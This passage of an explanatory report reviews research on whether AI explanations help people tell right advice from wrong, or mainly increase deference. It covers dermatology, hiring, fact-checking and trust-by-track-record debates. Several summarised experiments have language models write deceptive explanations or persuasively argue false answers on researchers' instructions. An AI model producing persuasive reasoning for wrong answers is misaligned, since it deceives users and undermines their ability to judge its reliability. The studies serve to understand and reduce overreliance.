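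Participants followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation, an ordinary paragraph of reasons, than when it gave none. The extreme version, with exaggerated and manipulative language, had a weaker effect, and it seems that this language put some people off. None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong, even though participants learned the right answer after every question.

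Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that argue for something false. Their 589 participants rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

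Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false claims may be more novel or emotional. But people who had already rated a headline roughly correctly had to change their rating more to agree with a deceptive explanation than with an honest one, which may also explain the difference. The comparison with bare verdicts is better evidence, because the AI was wrong in both groups and only the explanation differed.

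### When the user knows more than the AI

In many jobs, people are supposed to correct an AI because they have information it lacks. For example, a manager may have met the job applicant, or a nurse may have seen the patient walk. An explanation could help by showing them what the AI left out. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this by asking 752 people to act as hiring managers.

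Each applicant had scores for education and experience. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, judged a new applicant, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made a final choice, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. After 20 applicants, they also began to see a score for personality fit, which counted more than either of the other scores in the formula for the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw a short or long version of its reasoning.

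| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with AI, user had extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gain from extra score | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Everyone made better decisions with the personality score, but people who saw the AI's reasoning gained less from it. Chen and colleagues call the increased agreement a rise in trust, but they measured reliance. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so they were not just using the recommendation to avoid the work of forming a view.

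The agreement figures can also be read as evidence of persuasion. Without the personality score, the long reasoning reduced disagreements with the AI from 11.3% of decisions to 9.3%. With the score, it reduced them from 22.7% to 18.3%. The reasoning removed about a fifth of the disagreements in each case, even though people had much better grounds for disagreeing in the second. People who were weighing the AI's reasoning against what they knew should have kept a larger share of their disagreements there.

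The smaller accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues note that visible reasoning modestly improved decisions while people and the AI had the same information. The groups that saw the reasoning therefore started from a higher level, which would shrink their later gain even if they used the personality score just as well as the other groups did. The task was also artificial, with three scores and a known formula, and the researchers doubt that experts would behave the same way.

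Another experiment used real proposals and evaluators who knew more about the task. In 2026 the press widely reported that AI explanations had made the evaluators' decisions worse. The reports were based on *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 early-stage proposals submitted to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), describes 72 of the evaluators as experts and 156 as community screeners.

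Lane and colleagues compared evaluators who judged proposals alone, with an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each one, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely than those working alone to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Adding the rationale increased what the researchers call compliance but didn't improve the decisions. Evaluators were more likely to go along with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

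A newer version of the paper, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more critical of explanations. It reports that evaluators made better decisions with bare recommendations than when working alone, but not with recommendations that included rationales. The rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that a panel of experts would have kept, and made them less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. In the 2025 version, both kinds of AI help had improved decisions compared with working alone. Both versions found that adding rationales did not improve decisions, but it is less clear that rationales cancelled out the benefit of the recommendation.

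The rationales may also have had little effect on agreement overall. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for those who worked alone. If those figures are right, most of the deference came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale mattered mainly for rejections. A rejection also counted as "wrong" if a panel of four experts disagreed with it, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

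### Telling good reasons from the mere presence of reasons

Defenders of explanations can reply that there is nothing wrong with persuading people by good reasons. Khanna and colleagues mention an AI that diagnoses a heart attack and cites ST-segment elevation, a pattern on a heart tracing. Pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, can produce the same pattern. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis because of the tracing is responding to real evidence, even if the patient turns out to have pericarditis. Good evidence sometimes leads careful people to a wrong answer, so a rise in agreement with wrong advice does not prove that people ignored the reasons.

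This is a serious objection to how researchers often interpret these experiments, but it doesn't show that the extra agreement was justified. Evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If an AI can write an equally convincing paragraph for either answer, the fact that it wrote one is not evidence. The tracing is evidence because the doctor can look at it and knows what usually causes that pattern. If she accepts the diagnosis because the paragraph sounds like cardiology, she is complying, in this report's sense, and would also have accepted it for a worse reason.

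To separate these two responses, researchers need to vary a reason's content while keeping its presence, length and tone the same. Langer's design met most of these conditions. Comparing no reason with an empty one shows the effect of presence, and comparing an empty reason with a real one shows the effect of content. For small favors, presence raised compliance by 33 percentage points and content raised it by one more. For large favors, only content had an effect, raising compliance by 18 points.

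Khanna, Chen and Lane and their colleagues compared giving reasons with giving none, which measures the effect of an explanation's content together with the effect of its presence. A better experiment would attach sound, flawed and empty explanations to both right and wrong answers, and include participants who know the subject and participants who don't. Flawed and empty explanations should have much less effect than sound ones if content persuades, particularly on experts, but all three should work about equally well if presence does.

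Michigan Engineering describes an experiment in which clinicians used a deliberately biased AI model that reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. In one case the model highlighted areas outside the lungs of a patient who did not have pneumonia, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. This is some of the best evidence that people can overlook what an explanation contains, even when they have the training to see that it is irrelevant.

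Other results show that the content of explanations matters. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were less credible when their logic was invalid, meaning that the reason would not support the verdict even if it were true. Knowledge of the subject probably matters too, since laypeople in the dermatology experiment found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

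In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analyzed 80 chest X-rays with an AI whose answers and explanations could be right or wrong independently. Explanations improved their performance when the answer and explanation were both right or both wrong, but worsened it when the answer was right and the explanation contained many errors. So they noticed what the explanations said and treated a bad one as a sign of a bad answer. But when the AI was wrong and its explanation was correct, judging the answer by its explanation led them to agree with the wrong answer.

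## The case that trust should rest on track record and accountability

Most patients who take a doctor's advice cannot tell whether the reasoning behind it is sound. They know that the doctor trained for years, that other patients got better, and that someone will investigate if treatment goes badly wrong. Some researchers think trust in AI should work the same way. They argue that warranted trust in experts has mostly come from tested results and accountability for mistakes, and seldom from following the experts' reasons. On this view, the woman with the mole would need to know how often the chatbot misses melanomas and who will answer for it if it misses hers, and she would have little use for a paragraph about the mole's edges.

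The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general argument in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. Public bodies worried about losing people's trust were trying to win it back with targets, audits and published information. O'Neill thought that winning more trust was the wrong aim, because trust is good only if it goes to those who deserve it. She later used the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. She argued that an institution should first become competent, honest and reliable, and then give people evidence of this that they can assess. Publishing more information may not help, because people can't assess a flood of documents, and officials may write less candidly if they expect strangers to read everything.

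*AI Through Ethical Lenses*, an analysis of guidelines for AI in healthcare, finds that some of them shift attention from how well AI performs to how far people trust it. One includes the line "trust is key to facilitating the adoption of AI in medicine." O'Neill would first ask whether the AI is good enough to adopt.

### Judging a method by its results

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a method that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain why the method works. People were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone understood optics. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this view to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if there is good evidence that the system is reliable. That evidence might come from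 test results, the system's record, checks that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, or experts' knowledge of the field. They add that even when a doctor is justified in believing a diagnosis, what to do about it also depends on what the patient wants.

Doctors have long relied on treatments because of their track record, as Alex John London pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London also warns that a plausible explanation can take the place of evidence. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. The reasoning was sensible, but a large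 trial found that some of the drugs made patients more likely to die.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, while an aspirin tablet from a pharmacy is the same as the tablets in the trials. The old model's record is evidence about the new one only as far as the two behave alike, so someone has to keep testing.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam applied the argument to explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and a heat map highlights part of the lung. The doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to fluid in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a medically irrelevant texture in the image. She has to guess, and she will tend to assume that the model responded to what she would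 have looked for. Ghassemi and her co-authors concluded that current methods can't reassure anyone about a decision for a single patient, though they may help developers find faults in a model. They recommended thorough testing instead, including on patients from other hospitals.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a more recent position paper that Ghassemi also co-wrote, goes further. It proposes that qualified experts should test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the systems that pass. This would require no claims about what happens inside the model. It cites Hoffman's review of 34 systems that generated explanations, most of which gave users only shallow ones. This criticism applies to the explanations developers have built so far, and the maze experiments suggest that better ones are possible for some tasks.

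### When it makes sense to defer

If an adviser is right more often than the person it advises, deferring can be rational even for someone who doesn't understand the advice. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the classic version of this argument in his account of legitimate authority, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, he argued that people should follow an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgment would. Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from actions to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Both think the authority's view should replace a person's own reasons on the question, not be weighed alongside them.

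The arithmetic supports deferring to the chatbot, though that may sound servile. Suppose the chatbot judges 90% of moles correctly, the woman alone would judge 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 moles, they would disagree on 34, with the chatbot right on 27 and the woman right on seven. If she always defers, she is right 90% of the time. If she backs her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only 80% of the time. Understanding the chatbot's reasons would help her only if it helped her pick out the seven disagreements in which she is right.

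The argument fails if the adviser's reliability varies and the user doesn't know how. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall might be right about 97.5% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones, if one photograph in five is blurred. The woman would do better to trust herself on the blurred ones, but she couldn't learn that from the overall figure.

It also fails if she has information the chatbot lacks. If her mole has doubled in size since last month and the chatbot has seen only today's photograph, she has a reason to see a doctor, and its answer didn't take that reason into account. Raz's account allows for this, because an authority's judgment replaces only the reasons the authority was meant to weigh. Participants in the hiring experiment were in the same position, since they could see a personality score that was hidden from the AI.

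The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority says something absurd. Defenders of deference can answer that people should watch for signs that the authority is no longer an authority, such as a run of mistakes, but people would then need to be able to spot the mistakes.

Experts often defer to AI systems less than the systems' relative accuracy would justify. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes an experiment in which 180 radiologists in the United States and Vietnam diagnosed chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from an AI system that had outperformed two in three radiologists in earlier tests. Most of them would probably have done better by adopting its answers, yet the radiologists did no better with its help. However, some also had clinical information about the patients, so they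 may sometimes have had good reason to disagree with the system.

### How demands for reasons can distort expert work

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that asking experts to justify themselves to the public can make their work worse. Much of their expertise consists of recognizing reasons that outsiders can't see. If they must give reasons that outsiders will accept, they can invent some and carry on as before, which is dishonest, or make only decisions that outsiders will understand, which wastes their expertise.

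A health insurer might pay for a biopsy only if the dermatologist ticks a box for an uneven edge, mixed color or large size. An experienced dermatologist sometimes suspects a mole that meets none of these criteria. She can then tick a box falsely or skip the biopsy, and the patient may die if she skips it. Nguyen accepts that requiring public reasons also exposes corruption and prejudice, so he presents the damage to expertise as something to weigh against those benefits.

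AI developers face a similar choice. If laws or customers require reasons that laypeople can follow, a developer can restrict the model to factors laypeople understand, which may make it less accurate, or train it to write acceptable reasons that have little to do with how it works. But Nguyen's argument is also a problem for track records. A published error rate is a public standard too, and a company that customers judge by one number has an incentive to improve that number even if things it doesn't measure get worse.

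### Whether users can learn a track record

All of this assumes that people can find out how reliable an adviser is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn this from using an AI. They changed how accurate the AI was and watched whether people relied on it less, which resembles the experiment Jacovi and Miller proposed for measuring warranted trust.

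In the first experiment, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. They got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not that answer was right. Over the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. After each conversation, the students learned the right answer.

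The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody told them the right answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive the answers or not, and half of them talked with the AI. This time the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI had to talk them out of a right answer. The table shows how often the AI persuaded students on the final question.

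| | AI right on all four earlier questions | AI wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, told the right answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not told | 38% | 48% |

When students learned the right answers, they relied much less on an AI that had been wrong. When they didn't learn the answers, an AI that had been wrong every time persuaded them about as well as one that had always been right (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). By Jacovi and Miller's test, the reliance in those groups was unwarranted, because it didn't depend on how good the AI was.

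Students who had just watched the AI fail four times in a row still switched to its answer 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The same students rated the AI's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them relied on an adviser they said they would not trust.

A good track record can also mislead people. Among students who were confident and correct, those who had seen the AI get four questions right gave up their answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally accurate AI without learning the answers. The first group reasonably gave weight to the AI's record, but it was no guide to the fifth question, because the researchers had arranged for the AI to get that one wrong.

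The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants learned the right answers. Across all questions, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people's final answer matched the AI's 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. On the first question, before any adviser had a record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. An AI that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded 90% of people on the last one, compared with 55% for an AI that had been right on two. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see mistakes, rather than growing as they see successes.

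Jones and colleagues describe two earlier studies, from 2000 and 2021, with more hopeful results. In both, people learned how good an adviser was without being told the right answers. In one, the adviser guessed the years of historical events and gave a range for each, so a wild guess or a very wide range showed ignorance. In the other, people learned from whether a confident adviser agreed with them. Jones and colleagues prevented this second kind of learning by having the AI agree with students on exactly half of the early questions, and by choosing questions so that the students were wrong about half of them. Outside the laboratory, people can learn something about an AI's reliability from its answers on subjects they know well.

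The students also had no financial stake in their answers, and they had only five short conversations with an AI that had been told to mislead them. No chatbot in ordinary use is wrong every time. But being wrong every time should have made the bad adviser unusually easy to detect, and when students weren't given the correct answers, they still relied on it as much as on the good one.

More experience with the chatbot would not help the woman with the mole very much. To tell whether it misses 10% of melanomas or 20%, by the usual statistical standards, she would need to see how it handled about 70 confirmed melanomas, and most people never have one.

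Real conversations suggest that users check answers, but unevenly. Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies to checkable answers by whether they asked for a source or confirmation, disputed the answer, or simply carried on. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. The rate of checking may be higher, because the records don't show whether people looked something up elsewhere. On the other hand, asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is not an independent check, because the reply comes from the same source.

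Users checked answers more in some conversations than in others. In the most skeptical tenth of the longer conversations, they questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. That group included 14.0% of conversations about technical problems, compared with 5.2% of those about writing, possibly because users can see when a computer still doesn't work, which gives them the feedback that Jones and colleagues found people need.

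Doubting one answer may make people only a little warier of the next, if at all. Users who had questioned an answer went on to question more, by 25.5 percentage points, but most of that gap arose because some conversations involved more questioning throughout. Within the same conversation, estimates of the difference range from slightly negative to about eight points, depending on the method and the length of the conversation. This is only weak evidence that people fail to learn from mistakes, since a user who asks for a source and gets a good one has good reason to question less.

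### Who keeps the record

If users can't track how often an AI system is right, someone else has to. A hospital or regulator can follow thousands of cases and find out which moles turned out to be cancer. Accountability gives it a reason to do so, and complaints reveal mistakes it would otherwise miss. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) argues that certification ties a doctor to recognized training and professional oversight, and that a complaints procedure gives patients somewhere to go after the conversation is over. An AI model can't hold a license, but the organizations that build and deploy it can have similar obligations. Accountability can also make people persuasive where official reasons have failed, as canvassers from local communities showed during Liberia's Ebola outbreak.

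Fieldwork in hospitals suggests that clinicians' trust depends heavily on other people. *Holding AI to Account* (2022) draws on case studies of medical work, including breast screening and the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, to argue that trust between people rests on "natural accountability", the everyday ways colleagues make their work understandable and answerable to one another. In two Danish hospitals, Galsgaard and Buch found that radiology staff were developing a new kind of expertise in judging when to trust, question or override AI tools.

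It can be harder to say who is answerable for a system's actions than the staff who use it suggest. Dahlin (2023), in *And say the AI responded?*, watched hospital staff use CyberKnife, a robotic system that treats tumors with radiation. One published scale places it just below the highest level of autonomy for surgical robots. When Dahlin suggested that it was autonomous to some extent, a medical physicist she calls John objected that it was "just a machine over which we people are in total control." Yet John also explained that he specifies what he wants and what to avoid, and the software then works out how to arrange the beams, which can come from 120 positions around the patient. Dahlin found that staff sometimes spoke of the system as acting for itself and sometimes denied that it did. John can answer for the goals he set and for approving the plan, but it is less clear that he can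 answer for how the software arranged each beam.

Patients are even further from the evidence. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, men came to trust AI because they had good experiences with healthcare staff, believed in their expertise, and knew that staff were accountable. One man, Benjamin, mentioned his hernia operation, his new knee and his shoulder, and said the hospital had "very skillful people".

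A successful knee replacement isn't evidence about how well software reads prostate scans. Benjamin's trust could still be warranted if the hospital tests its AI carefully and would drop a system that got worse, because relying on the hospital would then protect him from a bad system. But he can't see whether it does. *The Wild West of Medicine* (2025) notes that few studies have looked at how individual hospitals govern the AI they use, so researchers don't know much about it either. Patients like Benjamin would probably trust a system just as much if the hospital had bought it because of a sales presentation.

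### Contesting a single mistake

Defenders of explanation reply that a track record doesn't help a person whose case was decided wrongly. Suppose a lender's model rejects a man because his credit file includes a stranger's unpaid debts. The model may be right 97% of the time, and the lender may have a complaints office. But unless someone tells him that the debts counted against him, he can only tell the office that he disagrees. Some laws grant a right to an explanation partly for this reason.

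Clinicians can be in the same position. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe that an AI system is trustworthy, and that opacity undermines it. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, staff at a Danish online mental health clinic said that explainability was particularly important to them. But one of the features they valued most was a chart of the model's confidence in its predictions, which is closer to a track record than to an explanation.

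Supporters of relying on track records can answer that people often contest a result without knowing the reasons for it. The woman can have a biopsy, which will show whether the chatbot was right, regardless of what it said about edges. This works where an independent test exists and someone will pay for it. The man with the wrong credit file has no such test, because nobody can show that he would have repaid a loan he never received.

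Accountability also depends on explanations more than its defenders sometimes admit. Someone investigating why a hospital missed a cancer will ask what the staff and the software did, and doctors have a professional duty to explain their decisions. But investigators have time and training that patients lack, so this is a better argument for keeping records that experts can examine than for adding an explanation to every answer.

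The experiments by Jones and colleagues give defenders of explanation some support. In the third experiment, some students never learned the right answers. In their early conversations, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, and 48% when it argued for a false one. Students who saw only the AI's answer followed it about equally often whether it was true (25%) or false (32%). Conversation seems to have helped students recognize false claims on questions where they were already confident, although the AI may argue better for answers it would have given anyway. But the students who resisted its false claims did not go on to distrust the AI, and by the final question they were as easy to persuade as those who had heard only true claims.

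## When explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

If explanations help people judge AI advice on its merits, they should widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If explanations mainly persuade, both rates should rise together. Experiments have supported both views. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the participants knew, whether they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and what they had available to check it against.

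### Moles and melanomas

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports the experiments closest to the case of the woman with the mole. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that their AI model was right about exactly 10 of each person's 12.

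Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others saw a heat map, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph in which GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, explained the answer. People judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly on their own and 75.8% with the AI's help. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or took away.

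| | AI was right | AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each kind of help had a larger effect than the one above it, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Because the question had only two answers, these figures also measure how much more often people agreed with the AI. The written explanation increased agreement with right advice by 4.8 points more than the bare answer did, and agreement with wrong advice by 6.5 points more. The additional harm from written explanations was statistically significant (*P* = 0.035), but the overall gains from the four kinds of help were too close to tell apart.

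The sensitivity index measures how well people separated right advice from wrong. It comes to 0.91 with the answer alone and 0.92 with the written explanation, assuming that people working alone were about as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the rest. On that assumption, the explanation made people more willing to agree with the AI but barely changed how well they could tell when it was right.

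Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and laypeople seem to have missed the problems the dermatologists saw. When the AI was right, people who saw a poor written explanation did about 12 points better than people who saw a poor heat map. The written explanations rarely invented features. More often, they applied the standard warning signs to faint or ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation said that one half of the mole did not match the other. A layperson who checked this against the photograph could easily have agreed, because the mole did look abnormal. To catch the mistake, she would have needed to know how irregular a harmless mole can be.

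### When following more wrong advice still pays

The written explanations made people follow more wrong advice, yet they produced the largest average gain. This happened because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the explanation's advantage over the bare answer, in percentage points, is

4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*) = 11.3*p* − 6.5

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 58%. With the AI right on 10 photographs out of 12, the advantage is 2.9 points, and it would be 4.2 points if the AI were right 95% of the time. The same sum for Khanna's medical students, who gained 6.3 points and lost 4.9, puts the break-even point at about 44%.

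An AI that is right only 58% of the time would lower these lay users' average accuracy however it presented its answers. By the same arithmetic, a bare answer beats no help only when the AI is right more than about 63% of the time, and a written explanation does so above about 61%. So if the effects stay the same size, any AI accurate enough to be worth consulting on this task would raise average accuracy most by explaining its answers in words. The effects might change with a worse model, since people could come to distrust it, but the students who argued with an AI that was always wrong stayed just as persuadable unless someone told them the right answers.

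The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If 100 people each judge 12 photographs, replacing the AI's answer alone with a written explanation adds about 48 correct decisions where the AI is right and removes about 13 where it is wrong. The change is worthwhile only if the harm from each correct decision lost is less than about 3.7 times the benefit of each one gained. Most of the improvement from AI help came from people recognizing harmless moles, which spares them worry and perhaps an appointment, while a missed melanoma can kill. A company that chose its explanations by average accuracy alone could therefore choose badly.

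It was sensible for these users to rely on the AI more, because accepting every answer would have scored 83.3%, well above what people achieved with any of the four kinds of help. But their trust would have been warranted only if they had some evidence that the model was reliable. The written explanation gave them only a plausible paragraph, which a much worse model would also have given them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT IMES that the non-experts did better because they relied more on the models, adding, "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

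This is evidence that the explanations did not help laypeople judge individual answers. It can't show whether their trust in the system was warranted, because nobody received a worse model for comparison.

### Expertise

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave a much harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had practiced for six years on average. The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

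The bare answer helped physicians most and the written explanation least, though the difference of about eight points could easily be chance. (The radiologists in the trial described earlier did best with step-by-step reasoning, so doctors do not always do better without explanations.) When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of help they had. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu's interpretation is that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while for novices the explanation can become part of the evidence.

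That may be right, but accuracy is poor evidence for it here. People who are right one time in nine can't get much less accurate, whereas the laypeople started at nearly 70%. The laypeople also had only two answers to choose from, so any who were wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. A physician who was wrong might have followed the AI or typed a different wrong diagnosis.

Because the tasks differed, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted a participant as deferential if she was correct only on cases the AI also got right. After they adjusted for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

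The comparison rules out the task as an explanation, but the measure counts some independent mistakes as deference. A student who disregards the AI's wrong diagnosis but gives a different wrong one still counts as deferential. Weaker diagnosticians will do this more often, and each participant saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%). Part of that gap would appear even if nobody deferred, though it is plausible that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

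The physicians' confidence is better evidence that they used the content of the explanations. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (*r* = 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held when the AI was wrong. Among laypeople, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. So explanations may help experts recognize which of their diagnoses are doubtful, and order tests for those, even when the explanations don't improve the diagnoses.

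### Answering before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also had about half the participants judge each photograph before seeing the AI's answer, while the rest saw the AI's answer first. Seeing it first increased the share of deferential laypeople by 8.4 points on average, though this was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written explanations.

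The evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's looks less clear than the researchers say. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of help and order, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four physicians. Order also had no measurable effect on final accuracy in either experiment.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued that people rarely analyze each AI recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. They designed features to interrupt this habit, called cognitive forcing functions, such as asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's. These features can reduce overreliance, but they take more effort to use.

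Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that people can miss good advice when they have to request it. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer automatically or had to press a key for it. When they had to press a key, they did so for only 26.5% of the pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, but people who had to press a key did slightly worse on the pairs the AI got right, because they often went without its answer.

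In another of the experiments, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer, without an explanation, only if it differed from theirs. The published figures imply that they switched to the AI's answer in 59% of disagreements where it was right and 16% where it was wrong. Having already studied the faces, they evidently had some sense of when to keep their own answers, but they also rejected about 41% of the corrections that would have helped them.

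This arrangement also gave people no reason to reconsider when they made the same mistake as the AI, because they saw no disagreement. Counting those cases, final answers matched a wrong AI answer in 2.8% of all decisions with delayed advice, compared with 2.1% when the AI's answer was on screen from the start. Overall accuracy was 93.2% with delayed advice and 92.3% with immediate advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

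Explanations may have little effect if they come after people have reacted to the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with visual pattern puzzles in which people saw the AI's prediction, gave an answer, and then saw an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change that could be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations.

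### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which links to outside sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did. The researchers asked 308 people eight factual yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

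| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | +5.2 points | +3.0 points |

Without explanations or sources, people followed Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes tended to sound more plausible than the truth. Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often, and the two increases were not reliably different. Sources led people to follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, as proponents of explanations would expect when people have something to check.

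Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 19.5% of the time without sources, 24.2% when they had sources but left them closed, and 37.0% when they opened one. Some of the benefit seems to have come from just having links available. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources encouraged slower, more careful thought. People who open links may also be more careful in general, so reading the sources probably explains only part of their higher accuracy.

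The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so readers could often see where the two disagreed. Forty-five participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. A chatbot that cites a page containing the same error, or a page that doesn't exist, would give its users much less protection against wrong answers.

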